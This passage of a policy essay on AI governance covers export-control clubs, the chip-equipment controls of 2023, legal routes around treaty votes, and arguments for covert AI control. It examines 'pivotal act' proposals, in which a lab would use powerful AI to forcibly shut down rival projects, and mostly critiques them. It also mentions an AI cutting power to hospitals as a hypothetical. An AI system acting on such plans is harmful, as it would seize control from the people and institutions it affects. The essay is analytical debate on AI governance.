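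Public acceptance of European integration weakened after governments signed the Maastricht Treaty in 1992, which turned a mainly economic community into a more political union with plans for a single currency. Danish voters rejected the treaty that June, and French voters barely approved it in September. In 2005 French and Dutch voters rejected a European constitution. The political scientists Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks argued in *A Postfunctionalist Theory of European Integration* (2009) that elections and referendums had politicised integration, so that the preferences of the public and of national parties now decided the outcome. They called this a "constraining dissensus".

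Hooghe and Marks (2019) argue in *Grand theories of European integration in the twenty-first century* that governments, civil servants and interest groups settle issues among themselves by default. An issue moves into mass politics when the stakes are high enough and, above all, when a party or movement is able to put it there. People then argue less about efficiency and more about national identity. During the euro crisis after 2008, nationalist parties and tabloids presented the rescue as a contest between nations. Frightened governments did too little, too late, and handed much of the work to the European Central Bank and other unelected bodies.

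Both sides can cite this history. The permissive consensus lasted about forty years, and the institutions that officials built in that time mostly survived its end. Hooghe and Marks note that the difficulty of undoing earlier steps makes it hard to turn back. Someone who wants an AI inspectorate in place before a disaster might consider forty years long enough. But Britain left the Union after a referendum in 2016, and the government could not cite the public's silence in earlier decades as approval. The public is also unlikely to be indifferent to AI. CeSIA's co-founder observes that in the American midterm campaign, anger about local data centres can cancel the effect of 200 million dollars of lobbying.

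### What the supplier clubs achieved

Supplier clubs are the closest governments have come to building lasting technology controls quietly. In a typical club, the members agree on a list of goods and on rules for selling them, and each member applies the rules through its own licensing office, without a treaty for legislatures to vote on.

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, was the earliest of the main Cold War export-control groups. The United States and several Western European governments set it up in November 1949 to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc, and Japan joined in 1952. It met in Paris, had no charter, and made decisions unanimously, so any member could block another's request for an exception. The governments kept its discussions confidential and for years said little about it in public. The European members had particular reason to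 keep quiet, because France and Italy had large communist parties that would have attacked an embargo run with Washington. The US Congress knew more than European voters did, and in 1951 it threatened to cut aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods.

CoCom's effect is hard to judge. Soviet computing and precision engineering did lag, but central planning would have held them back anyway. Documents that a KGB officer gave to French intelligence in the early 1980s revealed a large Soviet effort to steal or secretly buy Western technology, which suggests that the embargo hurt the Soviet Union but could be evaded. In the worst known breach, between 1982 and 1984, a Toshiba subsidiary sold the Soviet Union machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers, and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg supplied their electronic controls. The exporters had described the machines as simpler models.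 CoCom had no inspectors of its own and learned of the sales from an employee of a trading company. CoCom's members dissolved it in March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, admits Russia and gives no member a veto over another's sales.

The early Nuclear Suppliers Group offers better evidence that rivals can cooperate this way. In May 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Seven suppliers, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the next year. They kept the meetings confidential, which made it easier for France to attend, since it had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The members agreed to sell certain nuclear goods only under international inspection and to show restraint in selling plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium. They let the International Atomic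 Energy Agency publish the rules in 1978 but never made their negotiations public.

During those years France gave up plans to sell plutonium-separation plants to South Korea and Pakistan, although direct American pressure probably did more than the group. Pakistan meanwhile bought uranium centrifuge parts piece by piece, many of them ordinary industrial goods that the list did not cover. The group then held no full meeting between 1978 and 1991, when members met again because they had discovered how much Iraq had bought for its weapons programme. In 1992 they added a list of goods with both civil and nuclear uses. Developing countries have long complained that the group is a cartel of the countries that already have the technology.

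The Missile Technology Control Regime also began in private. Six Western governments and Japan's negotiated it quietly from about 1983 and announced it in April 1987. Its strictest rule is a presumption against selling rockets that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, roughly what an early nuclear warhead needed. The rules are a political promise that each member interprets for itself. The regime helped to stop Condor II, a missile that Argentina was developing with Egyptian and Iraqi backing, and Argentina later joined. It could do much less about North Korea, which stayed outside and sold missiles to Iran, Syria and Pakistan.

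Governments formed the Australia Group because they restricted exports of different chemicals. In 1984 United Nations investigators confirmed that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran. Western companies had sold Iraq some of the ingredients, and a buyer refused by one country could try another. Australia gathered fifteen states in Brussels in June 1985 to align their lists of controlled chemicals. The group has no charter, and its members publish the lists but keep their discussions and notices of refused sales confidential. The group later added biological agents and laboratory equipment to the lists, and its membership has grown to more than forty.

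Common lists closed the gap that had let Iraq shop around, but members still had to police their own firms. The West German company Imhausen-Chemie helped Libya build a chemical weapons factory at Rabta while West Germany belonged to the group. In January 1989 the West German government played down American press reports about the factory, then had to admit they were right. It tightened its export laws soon afterwards, so in this case an outcry got more out of a member government than three years of confidential meetings had.

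### Chip-making machines since 2023

The nearest equivalent for AI concerns the machines that make advanced chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of these machines to China. American manufacturers objected that Dutch and Japanese rivals could take over their sales, so Washington asked both governments to follow. Officials from the three countries reached an understanding in January 2023 but published no text. Mark Rutte, then the Dutch prime minister, said the subject was too sensitive for his government to say much.

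The measures soon became public. The Dutch trade minister informed parliament by letter in March, and new licensing rules took effect in September. Japan published a draft covering 23 kinds of equipment, invited comments, and applied the rules from July. Neither country named China as the target. Anyone can read what a Dutch or Japanese company may not sell without a licence, but the governments have not published what they promised each other in return, or whether they agreed on further steps. This makes it a quiet arrangement under the definitions used here.

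The arrangement has lasted, and its members have tightened it. In 2024 the Dutch government took over the licensing of two older types of lithography machine that the United States had been controlling under its own rules, and in April 2025 it added some measuring and inspection equipment. When the United States extended its controls to foreign-made machines in December 2024, it exempted those from Japan and the Netherlands. The arrangement also has weak points. China accounted for about half of the revenue that ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, earned from new systems in the first quarter of 2024, as customers there received older models they had ordered earlier. Machines already in China also need servicing, which Washington has pressed its partners to restrict.

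### Legal routes around a treaty vote

None of this required breaking the law. An American president can avoid the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs by making an executive agreement, which is an international commitment outside the treaty process, or by making a promise that is not legally binding.

| Route in the United States | Approval at home | What officials must disclose |
|---|---|---|
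| Treaty | Two-thirds of the Senate | The text, before the vote |
| Executive agreement resting on a statute | A majority of both houses, before or after signing | The text, to Congress and normally to the public |
| Executive agreement on the president's own authority | None | The same |
| Non-binding commitment | None | The text, if the commitment is important enough |
| Matching national export rules | None, if existing law allows them | The rules, but not always the understanding behind them |

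Roughly nine in ten American international agreements since the Second World War have been executive agreements. Most rest on an earlier act of Congress, so Congress has often consented in general terms without seeing the agreement itself. Other countries have similar options. The British government must lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it, but that rule does not apply to memorandums that are not legally binding.

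Governments can act fastest through export controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the US Commerce Department restrict the export of goods for reasons of national security without first inviting public comment, as agencies usually must. The department can even impose a restriction by writing to a single company, as it did in August 2022 when it told Nvidia that its best AI chips now needed a licence for China. Nvidia disclosed the letter within a week because it had to warn its shareholders.

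Governments that can act quickly can also reverse themselves quickly. In April 2025 the Trump administration required licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. By July it was promising to grant them. Congress voted on neither decision. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was public, but it was also a political commitment that the Senate had never approved as a treaty, and a new president abandoned it in 2018. Acting without a legislative vote gives little protection to a regime that has to outlast several governments, because each of them can leave on its own.

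Congress has tried to ensure that it is at least told about such commitments. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required the State Department to send Congress the text of every binding executive agreement within 60 days, and to send classified ones to the foreign affairs committees in confidence, but it did not cover non-binding promises. An amendment in force since September 2023 requires monthly reports, which must also cover non-binding commitments that could significantly affect foreign policy or that a senior member of the relevant committees asks about in writing. The department must also put unclassified texts online within 120 days. The amendment exempts non-binding commitments made under the authority of the military or the intelligence agencies. The chip-equipment understanding was reached eight months before the amendment took effect.

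Officials have not consistently met the older duties to report and publish executive agreements. Three law professors, Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith (2020), sued for the records they used in *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements*. They found gaps in what the executive reported to Congress, larger gaps in what it published, and some agreements for which it claimed doubtful legal authority. Congress rarely objected. Its members may have had little interest in agreements their constituents had not heard of, in which case the permissive consensus extended to Congress.

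The international duty to disclose agreements is older and weaker. Secret alliances had helped to discredit diplomacy before the First World War, and Article 102 of the United Nations Charter requires members to register every treaty and international agreement with the UN, which then publishes it. A state that fails to register an agreement cannot rely on it before a UN body such as the International Court of Justice. This penalty does not affect governments that never meant to sue each other, and the article does not cover purely political commitments. Megan Donaldson's *The Survival of the Secret Treaty* (2017) traces how secret agreements persisted alongside the rule.

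A document can be legally binding even if governments call it informal. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that signed minutes of a meeting between the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain were a binding agreement, although Bahrain's minister said he had never intended to make one. Two governments that initial a private note about training limits could likewise find that they have made a treaty and should have registered it.

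### When quiet agreement has held

The clubs worked best when a few suppliers controlled the goods and all of them belonged. The most advanced lithography machines meet this condition because one Dutch company makes them all. Missiles never met it. China was outside the control regime when it sold Saudi Arabia missiles with a range of over 2,000 kilometres, a deal that came to light in 1988, within a year of the regime's announcement. The members' restraint made the sale more attractive, because the buyer had fewer other suppliers. Any country that can learn to make chip equipment now has the same incentive, and Chinese firms are trying to do so.

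Ordinary citizens also saw little economic harm from these controls, since refusing a licence for a chemical precursor puts few people out of work. The dispute over the Siberian gas pipeline, by contrast, put jobs at risk. In June 1982 the Reagan administration, which wanted to punish Moscow over martial law in Poland, forbade European companies to supply turbines and compressors for the pipeline if they used American technology. CoCom had not listed this equipment, so the United States was acting without its allies' agreement. One of the firms was John Brown Engineering at Clydebank, in a part of Scotland with high unemployment. Margaret Thatcher was about as close an ally as Reagan had, yet her government ordered British firms to honour their contracts. France ordered an American-owned factory to do the same. Reagan withdrew the ban in November. The governments involved all still opposed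 the Soviet Union, but the threat to jobs had made the embargo a domestic political issue.

The agreements also depended on members continuing to fear the same thing. During the Korean War, CoCom adopted stricter limits on trade with China than with the Soviet Union. After the armistice, British exporters saw little sense in the difference, especially since China could get many of the goods through the Soviet Union. In 1957 Britain announced that it would drop the extra limits, and most other members followed. Similarly, in 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India, whose bomb test had prompted the group's creation, under pressure from the United States, which now wanted India as a partner. The group still restricts trade with other countries, so an exception need not end an agreement, but the rule no longer applies equally.

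Every club depended on national officials to enforce the list against their own exporters. Toshiba's machines got through because Japanese officials accepted a false description, and Imhausen's business continued partly because the West German government was slow to investigate. Confidentiality made both failures easier to miss, since journalists and rival companies could not compare what a member had promised with what it licensed. A club can partly fix this without opening its meetings, for instance by publishing how many licences each member grants and refuses.

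The clubs never had to restrain people at home. CoCom's members kept building better computers, and the missile regime's members kept their missiles. In March 1995 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo underground. Japan belonged to the Australia Group, but the sect had bought chemicals inside Japan through companies it controlled, and export licensing does not cover domestic sales. Limits on AI training would mostly fall on companies in the countries that agreed to them, so the clubs are a better precedent for withholding chips than for limiting how chip owners use them.

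## The case for acting in secret, and the objections to it

Hardly anyone openly defends covert global control, so the case for it has to be pieced together from people who each hold part of it. Bostrom has catalogued the ways true information can do harm, but he doesn't recommend a secret regime. Game theorists have modelled races in which the risk of catastrophe slows nobody down, and a defender of secrecy could add that announcing a plan would make such a race worse. Some moral philosophers think secrecy can make an otherwise wrong act right. Some people in AI safety circles have argued that the first group to build safe, very capable AI should use it to stop everyone else. The shortage of open advocates is weak evidence that few people agree, because a sincere believer would have good reason to keep quiet.

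### Knowledge that is dangerous to spread

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm, or enables somebody to cause it. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, can be hazardous. So can a general idea, since demonstrating that a nuclear bomb works makes it more likely that somebody else will build one. Drawing attention to facts that are already public can also do harm, because a person who wants to kill many people has countless methods to choose from, and public debate about the worst ones makes it easier to find an effective one.

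A debate about a control regime could create all these hazards. Witnesses who want a legislature to cap AI training might describe the capability they fear and the methods that lead to it. To show that inspections would work, they would have to discuss how a violator would hide. Any reader of Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison can already learn what size of facility satellites reliably find.

Usually, though, legislators can debate a rule without seeing instructions for making the dangerous technology. The exception is a danger nobody has heard of. In Bostrom's thought experiment about a bomb made from glass, metal and a battery, a law against owning all three would reveal the method. This seems to be the best case for hiding a plan's purpose, but a government could hardly remove the batteries from every home without people asking why. Superintelligence is different because the idea is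 already public.

Bostrom also warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices it infers that the hidden idea is valuable. He considers the memoir *Spycatcher* rather dull, but it became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. He adds that "Secrecy breeds corruption" and that restrictions on information have often served special interests. Governments can also respond without hiding anything, for instance by not funding research that might reveal an easier way to build something dangerous.

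One hazard on his list is that a system that collects data on citizens may work as intended under a trustworthy government and then pass to a worse one. This counts against covert regimes, because if one kept a hidden register of chip owners, nobody outside the government would know there was a register to dismantle.

### Warning the people who are racing

If companies learn in June that a training cap will start in January, they have six months to train as much as they can. A similar rush preceded the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests. In August of that year, President Eisenhower announced that the United States would suspend testing from 31 October if the Soviet Union did the same. Between 12 September and 30 October, the United States carried out 37 tests, some of them very small, and the Soviet Union also tested heavily. Yet both countries then stopped testing for nearly three years, so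 the rush did not prevent the moratorium from holding.

Fear of catastrophe may also fail to restrain the people racing to build a powerful technology. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks. It derives a "suicide region", a set of conditions under which rational actors deploy a system early even though they expect to end up worse off.

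A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose deploying first is worth 10 to either of two companies, but carries a 20 per cent chance of a disaster worth −100 to each. If both wait, each gets 0. A company that deploys can expect 10 minus 20, or −10, and a company that waits while its rival deploys can expect −20. So a company that expects its rival to deploy will hurry to do so first. If the risk doubles to 40 per cent, the figures become −30 and −40, and the company still hurries. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the gap between the point at which actors deploy and the point best for society widens as the risk grows. Warning disasters, such as an AI cutting power to hospitals, would not change the outcome.

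The paper does not model announcements, so a defender of secrecy must also assume that a public plan would convince each company that its rivals were about to hurry. But information can also slow a race. In the example, a company that is sure its rival will wait gets 0 by waiting and −10 by deploying, so it waits. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models states choosing between racing and safety, and concludes that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium if they regard catastrophe as worse than losing to a rival. Each government would need to know that the other sees the danger this way. Two governments with a covert plan would tell each other, but companies and other countries would still have to guess.

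Governments can also prevent a last-minute rush more simply, by making a rule take effect the day it is announced or by counting towards the limit every chip bought since the bill appeared. Either method requires officials to keep the timing confidential for some weeks, after which the rule is public.

### When the stakes are extinction

The moral argument for secrecy starts from a case in which an open process would fail and everybody would die. Going ahead without consent may then seem a minor wrong by comparison. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick gave this argument a theoretical basis in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). As a utilitarian, he judged acts by the total happiness they produce, and he held that it may be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly.

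The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains Sidgwick's view with the examples of celibacy and lying. Society can openly permit celibacy, because most people will still want to marry. If it openly permitted useful lies, people would gradually lose their dislike of lying and tell harmful ones too. A utilitarian may therefore tell the occasional useful lie, but shouldn't say publicly that doing so is permissible. Sidgwick concluded that "the doctrine that esoteric morality is expedient should itself be kept esoteric."

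*What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality* (Cholbi 2020) defines a moral theory as esoteric if its truth would give some people sufficient reason not to believe it and rely on it. Ministers running a covert AI regime on such a theory would accept that the threat of extinction justifies deceiving voters, but would want voters to keep believing that nothing justifies deceiving them.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer, in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), defend Sidgwick's view that secrecy can sometimes make an act right. This follows if an act is right or wrong because of its consequences, and those consequences depend on who finds out. Brad Hooker, a rule consequentialist, replied in *Publicity in morality* (2010). He had earlier required moral rules to be ones that people could openly acknowledge, teach and use to justify their behaviour to others.

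Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's view "Government House utilitarianism", after the residence of a colonial governor. In this view, a small elite knows the real reasons for the rules, and everyone else lives under them. The legal philosopher David Luban thought even this name too mild and called the view "conspiratorial utilitarianism", because Sidgwick would also have the elite hide the fact that it was hiding anything. Williams's objection implies that a covert AI regime would wrong people even if it worked, because officials would have managed them like colonial subjects.

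A consequentialist may accept the wrong of acting in secret to save everyone. But the stakes are the same for an open plan, so they favour secrecy only if the covert plan is more likely to prevent extinction. Suppose an open attempt has a 30 per cent chance of producing a regime that lasts, and a covert one has an 80 per cent chance of getting started. The covert plan is more likely to succeed only if, once started, it has more than a 37.5 per cent chance of lasting (0.3 divided by 0.8). That threshold is higher if exposure would spoil later open attempts. The case for secrecy therefore depends heavily on how often such secrets come out, and officials who hide a plan also lose the critics who might have corrected their estimates.

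Being known to hold this view also damages credibility. In *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*, the economist Bryan Caplan accuses Singer of softening his public moral demands as a "noble lie", and treats an interview about the secrecy paper as confirmation. Caplan may be wrong, but Singer cannot easily dispel the suspicion by denying it. A government that had endorsed esoteric morality would face the same difficulty whenever it said its inspectors had no hidden purpose.

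### Pivotal acts

In the AI safety debate, a "pivotal act" is a decisive step by a single group to stop others from building dangerous AI. The AI researcher Andrew Critch set out the argument for such acts, to attack it, in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). According to the argument, AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully with human values. If the first group to build a safe system lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe system eventually. The first group should therefore use its AI to shut the others down, by force if necessary. Critch had heard this argument from dozens of people, at least a dozen of whom meant it seriously, although the leading AI companies did not seem to agree with them. A group with such a plan would have a strong reason to hide it, because its rivals would otherwise prepare to defend themselves.

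Critch accepts the premises, with a small change of wording, but not the conclusion. He argues that the group that builds the AI doesn't have to be the one that stops everyone else. Before the group reaches AGI, it will probably develop other surprising capabilities. It can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger, and those outsiders can help bring in regulation. Critch agrees that humanity should be able to shut down a runaway system in an emergency, but he objects to AI developers planning to do it themselves.

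He also argues that the intention does harm before anyone acts on it. A team that expects to overpower everyone else will struggle to cooperate with outsiders in good faith. As it grows, its members will distrust new colleagues who doubt the plan. Staff leave and talk, so other companies learn that the team is prepared to invade their property. Those companies become frightened and take more risks to get ahead. If the team obtains a powerful system, its members will feel pressure to use it before anybody can stop them.

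Critch offers these as predictions and does not test them against past cases. Most would also apply to governments. For example, if a government discovered that two others had secretly agreed to restrict its chips, it would wonder what else they had agreed to.

One commenter on the post thought that advocates of pivotal acts were less confused than Critch supposed, and simply doubted that anyone could persuade global institutions to act. For them, "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." British legislators have since listened more readily than such pessimists might have expected, but neither the British government nor Congress has agreed to a prohibition. Another commenter asked why a safe AI couldn't protect people from unsafe ones through better defences and deterrence, without shutting anyone down.

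*Pivotal acts means something specific* objects that critics rely on generalities, such as the claim that heroism never makes a big difference in real life. If humanity were in the exceptional situation, a general rule would not reveal it. This answers critics who appeal only to history, but not Critch's point about fear, which would probably be greater in an unprecedented race than in an ordinary one.

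### Five groups that can each act alone

Even groups that care only about the common good can act too often when each is free to act alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why. Suppose five groups could each carry out a pivotal act that would do more harm than good, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it good. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent, so the chance that at least one acts is about 41 per cent. For N groups with an error rate of p, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The most optimistic group therefore decides for everybody. Similarly, the winner of an auction may have overpaid, since every other bidder valued the item less (Armstrong, 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*).

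The formula assumes that the groups' errors are independent, meaning that one group's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. But groups that read the same papers and hire from the same circle will tend to be wrong together. The table keeps each group's error rate at 10 per cent and varies how much of that risk the groups share. In the middle row, half of each group's risk comes from a misleading report that would fool all five, and half from the group's own mistakes.

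| Errors among the five groups | Any one group can act | Three of the five must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 0.9% |
| Half shared | 28% | 5% |
| Fully shared | 10% | 10% |

When anyone can act alone, a rash act is less likely if people tend to make the same errors. But shared errors also make a vote less useful, because adding voters who are wrong in the same way doesn't correct the mistake. Cremer and Kemp complain that the field is small and unrepresentative, and a vote among the members of such a field would catch few of the errors they share.

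Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which each group becomes less likely to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. A group can share its reasoning with the others, or it can require a higher estimated benefit before it acts. In one of their examples, a group that knows three others face the same choice should act only if its estimate of the benefit exceeds the typical size of its errors. A group can also keep its opinion but defer to a collective decision. American microbiologists did this in 1974, when they paused recombinant DNA research, which joins genes from different organisms, until scientists had discussed the risks at the Asilomar conference the next February.

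Groups that hide their plans from one another cannot compare reasoning or hold a vote. They could still imagine a vote and abide by the likely result, as the paper suggests for cases where communication is impossible. But each group would be guessing, and might easily assume that others share its views. The paper also does not settle who should have a vote. If two of the three groups able to act are in favour, but nearly all of the millions of people affected are against, it may be morally better to count the votes of everyone affected.

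Fear can lead someone to act alone, as it did the physicist Joseph Rotblat. In 1939 he realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he told colleagues because he thought the Germans were likely to build a bomb. Bostrom and colleagues credit him with setting off Britain's atomic bomb project by doing so. He later decided he had overestimated the German threat.

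The same arithmetic also counts against requiring everyone's consent. If five states must all ratify a good treaty, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting it, the treaty fails 41 per cent of the time. The paper treats this as a form of the same curse and cites UN Security Council vetoes as an example. The argument therefore favours deciding by majority over letting one actor decide alone or requiring unanimity.

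*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes an admission in the paper it responds to, that many advances came from mavericks whose contemporaries would have stopped them. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote on the leak among people with access to the papers. But he is an odd precedent for covert control, because he acted alone to let the public judge what its government had hidden.

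### Secret details under a public rule

There is a middle position between hiding a whole regime and publishing everything about it. In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argues that some policies citizens might approve cannot work if everyone knows about them, yet citizens cannot judge what they don't know. He concludes that a particular secret can be justified if the public has debated the rule permitting it. Luban reaches a similar position by asking how general a principle should be before applying Kant's publicity test to it. A principle that allows surprise audits passes the test, although one that names the date of an audit would fail.

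If the rule is too general, however, it excuses almost anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy develops an example of Luban's in which the courts' true aim is peace, but they let people believe it is justice. Judges could not announce this without losing the trust that keeps the peace. They could perhaps announce a broader rule that officials may let people mistake one legitimate aim for another when that works best. Governments could defend a covert AI regime with the same rule. Thompson's requirement of a real debate matters because citizens need to know what kinds of things officials may hide, who will check them, and when the secrecy will end.

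Luban also suggests looking at why publicity would defeat a plan. If people would block it on morally justifiable grounds, that is a sign that the plan is unjust, but opposition for other reasons may not be.

Inspection schedules pass both tests. A legislature can openly approve a treaty that allows unannounced inspections and specifies who may know the dates. Publishing the dates would help only a cheat who wanted to move his chips, and he has no claim to that help. The inspectorate can report that a visit took place once it is over. The same reasoning covers the names of whistleblowers and the technical details that inspectors see. An inspectorate could even refuse to say whether it suspects a particular site. Americans call this a Glomar response, in which an agency neither confirms nor denies that a document exists. Such a refusal is defensible if the public has debated the grounds for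 it and somebody checks how officials use it.

Hiding the regime's existence fails because citizens never debated a rule that would allow it, and if they knew of the plan they might defeat it by voting the government out or challenging its searches in court, as they are entitled to do. Defenders of secrecy may reply that voters would object only out of ignorance, and Luban does discount distrust that comes merely from a liking for simple ideas. But this would let the planners decide which objections to their own plan count as ignorant. *Democratic Authority and State Secrecy* revisits Thompson's defence using the idea that political authority binds people whatever it commands. Even if it does, a company can hardly have a duty to obey a cap it has never heard of.

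A harder case is a brief secret operation against a foreign project that seems about to cause a catastrophe. American law allows the president to order covert action abroad, requires reports to members of Congress, and forbids using covert action to influence politics or public opinion at home. Such an operation could be authorized under a law that Americans were free to debate, although people in the target country had no say in it.

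Officials can justify keeping technical data secret because spreading it is dangerous, and keeping a starting date secret until the rule takes effect because announcing it could cause a rush. Only the argument from extinction could justify keeping the plan itself secret. To rely on it, officials must believe that open attempts are nearly hopeless, that their secret will last, and that their own judgement of both is sound. The unilateralist's curse is a reason to doubt that judgement, particularly if others with the same evidence have decided not to act. At most, the argument could excuse a short emergency measure that officials disclose afterwards. A lasting regime would need the cooperation of thousands of people in companies and agencies, and officials could not keep asking for it without explaining its purpose.

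## The case against global control of technology

Some critics think the public is right to distrust plans for global control, and that better communication would only help a bad plan win support. Asking for consent first would not reassure them, because frightened people may vote for an institution they can never remove. Like Bostrom, these critics expect the public to back drastic measures after the loss of a few cities, but they see that support as a danger.

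### Peter Thiel's argument

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, makes the best-known version of this argument, in religious terms. In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a tyrant who imitates Christ and rules the world shortly before the end of history. Thiel says the word can mean a person or a system, and in his political argument he uses it to mean a single world state. He uses "Armageddon", the site of the last battle in the Bible, to mean the destruction of the world by nuclear weapons, a pandemic or AI.

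In an interview that the Hoover Institution recorded in October 2024, Thiel starts with two novels from around 1900 in which a charismatic man takes over the world, though neither author explains convincingly how he does it. Thiel thinks the atomic bomb supplies the explanation. Since 1945 people have known that technology might kill everyone, so a would-be ruler could win power by constantly talking about that danger and offering to prevent it. He would promise "peace and safety", a phrase from one of St Paul's letters. That promise would have persuaded few people to give up their freedom in 1750, but it might persuade many when the alternative is the end of the world.

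A 1946 film called *One World or None* urged worldwide control of atomic energy. Its title leaves little real choice, since nobody wants the world to end. Thiel rephrases the choice as "Antichrist or Armageddon?", which makes both options sound terrible and gives people a reason to look for a third. In *Voyages to the End of the World*, which he wrote with Sam Wolfe for First Things in 2025, the Christian answers "Neither".

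Thiel then asks what a world state would have to do. His interviewer, Peter Robinson, reads from Bostrom's paper on the vulnerable world, and Thiel attacks what he calls "the Bostrom argument". To stop anyone from programming a dangerous AI, he says, the authorities would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere", and a body able to do that could control everything else. It would also have to discourage unusual opinions, since these lead some scientists to forbidden research. (Bostrom himself expected little from changing people's motives.) Thiel compares the result to an East Germany that nobody could leave, and suspects that taxes would be high. Letting towns and regions make their own decisions wouldn't help much, because only the top level could enforce a ban on nuclear weapons.

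A halt to technology would also damage politics. Without growth, one group can gain only at another's expense, and Thiel expects this to make people nastier and governments more autocratic. He accepts that some new technologies are dangerous but thinks not developing them is more dangerous. *EA as Antichrist* summarizes his view as being that AI is the only promising way out of stagnation, so halting it would be especially harmful. The world state might also fail to stop a dangerous AI, which would then kill people even though they had given up their liberty to prevent it.

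Finally, Thiel argues that people should worry more about a world state than about Armageddon, because hardly anyone does. Newspapers discuss the end of the world freely, he says, while a person who mentions the Antichrist sounds as if he comes from another planet. This is the weakest step in his argument, because it is the word "Antichrist" that sounds strange, not the fear of an all-seeing state. That fear is hardly neglected, since *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is one of the most famous novels in English and the US government openly rejects global control of AI.

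### From the lectures to the essays

Thiel developed the theme in four private lectures in San Francisco in September 2025. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures*, he described the modern Antichrist as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He listed Bostrom, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg among the Antichrist's "legionnaires". He also pointed to the existing network of tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions that makes it hard to hide money. This network is a better example of creeping control than the United Nations because no single treaty created it.

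The lectures offered no "systematic formula" for resistance. Thiel comes closest to a policy in the Hoover interview, where he wants to keep trade between nations but have treaties negotiated by people who don't believe in free trade, since they will argue over every term. He also hopes for a *katechon*, a Greek word for the force that holds the Antichrist back in another of Paul's letters. A theologian writing for USC Dornsife points out that Paul never explains what this force is. Thiel thinks the United States is the natural candidate, but he sees that a country strong enough to prevent a world state might become one. The UnPopulist's *Peter Thiel Looks Everywhere for the Antichrist Except the Mirror* quotes him as saying that anything too weak to become the Antichrist "probably isn't that good as a katechon".

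Thiel returned to the subject on 13 July 2026, when he published "The Pope and the Antichrist". The long extract in Il Foglio's *Thiel, the Pope and the Antichrist* (2026) is mostly theology and does not mention AI regulation. Thiel argues that Pope Benedict XVI believed he was living near the end of time and should have said so sooner. He also attacks the theologian Hans Küng, who hoped that a shared ethic would bring peace between nations.

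Thiel had been more direct about AI at the Aspen Ideas Festival two weeks earlier. According to the National Catholic Reporter, he accused Pope Leo XIV, whose encyclical calls for regulation of AI, of "working for the Chinese Communists". He reasoned that American policymakers might listen to the pope but Chinese leaders would not. In October 2026 he finished another four lectures in Nashville. In those lectures, according to Talking Points Memo's *A Gothic Telling of Peter Thiel's Rivalry With the Antichrist* (2026), "peace and safety" stood for the global regulatory state, with the UN and the American drug regulator as examples.

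### Whether the argument depends on who makes it

In *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet at his 'Antichrist' theory*, Lichtenberg (2026) observes that Thiel's description of the Antichrist exactly matches the people who want to regulate him. Thiel co-founded Palantir, which sells surveillance technology, and has invested in AI. Lichtenberg accepts that the theology may be sincere, but objects that it ends the discussion, because nobody can debate the details of a carbon price with someone who thinks its supporters serve the Antichrist.

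Thiel's investments are a good reason to check the claims that suit him, such as that stagnation is worse than the risks of AI, but they don't make those claims false. Without the religious language, the argument is that fear leads people to accept powers they would otherwise refuse, and that power is hard to take back from a ruler who has no rivals and whose subjects cannot leave. People with no stake in Palantir have made the same argument.

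One objection that does affect the merits is that a tyrant can get surveillance technology whether or not anyone signs a treaty. The WinePress' *Palantir's Peter Thiel Takes His Deranged Antichrist Lectures To The Vatican* reprints an exchange in which Ross Douthat of the New York Times asked Thiel whether an Antichrist might simply use the tools that Palantir was building. Thiel replied that he obviously didn't think he was helping one, and went back to talking about stagnation.

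The other objection comes from Blaze Media's *A tech-fueled Antichrist would be bad. Obsessing over the Antichrist is worse*, which asks why a world ruler would stop technology when each new breakthrough could increase his power. A ruler could suppress some technologies and develop others. Soviet officials locked up photocopiers while their engineers built missiles. Thiel and Wolfe's own essay discusses a Japanese comic in which a world government suppresses old inventions and keeps a weapon like a nuclear bomb for itself. Such selective control is a more believable danger than an end to all science, and an AI treaty could produce it if governments exempted their own laboratories.

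### Tyranny that lasts, and powers that outlive the crisis

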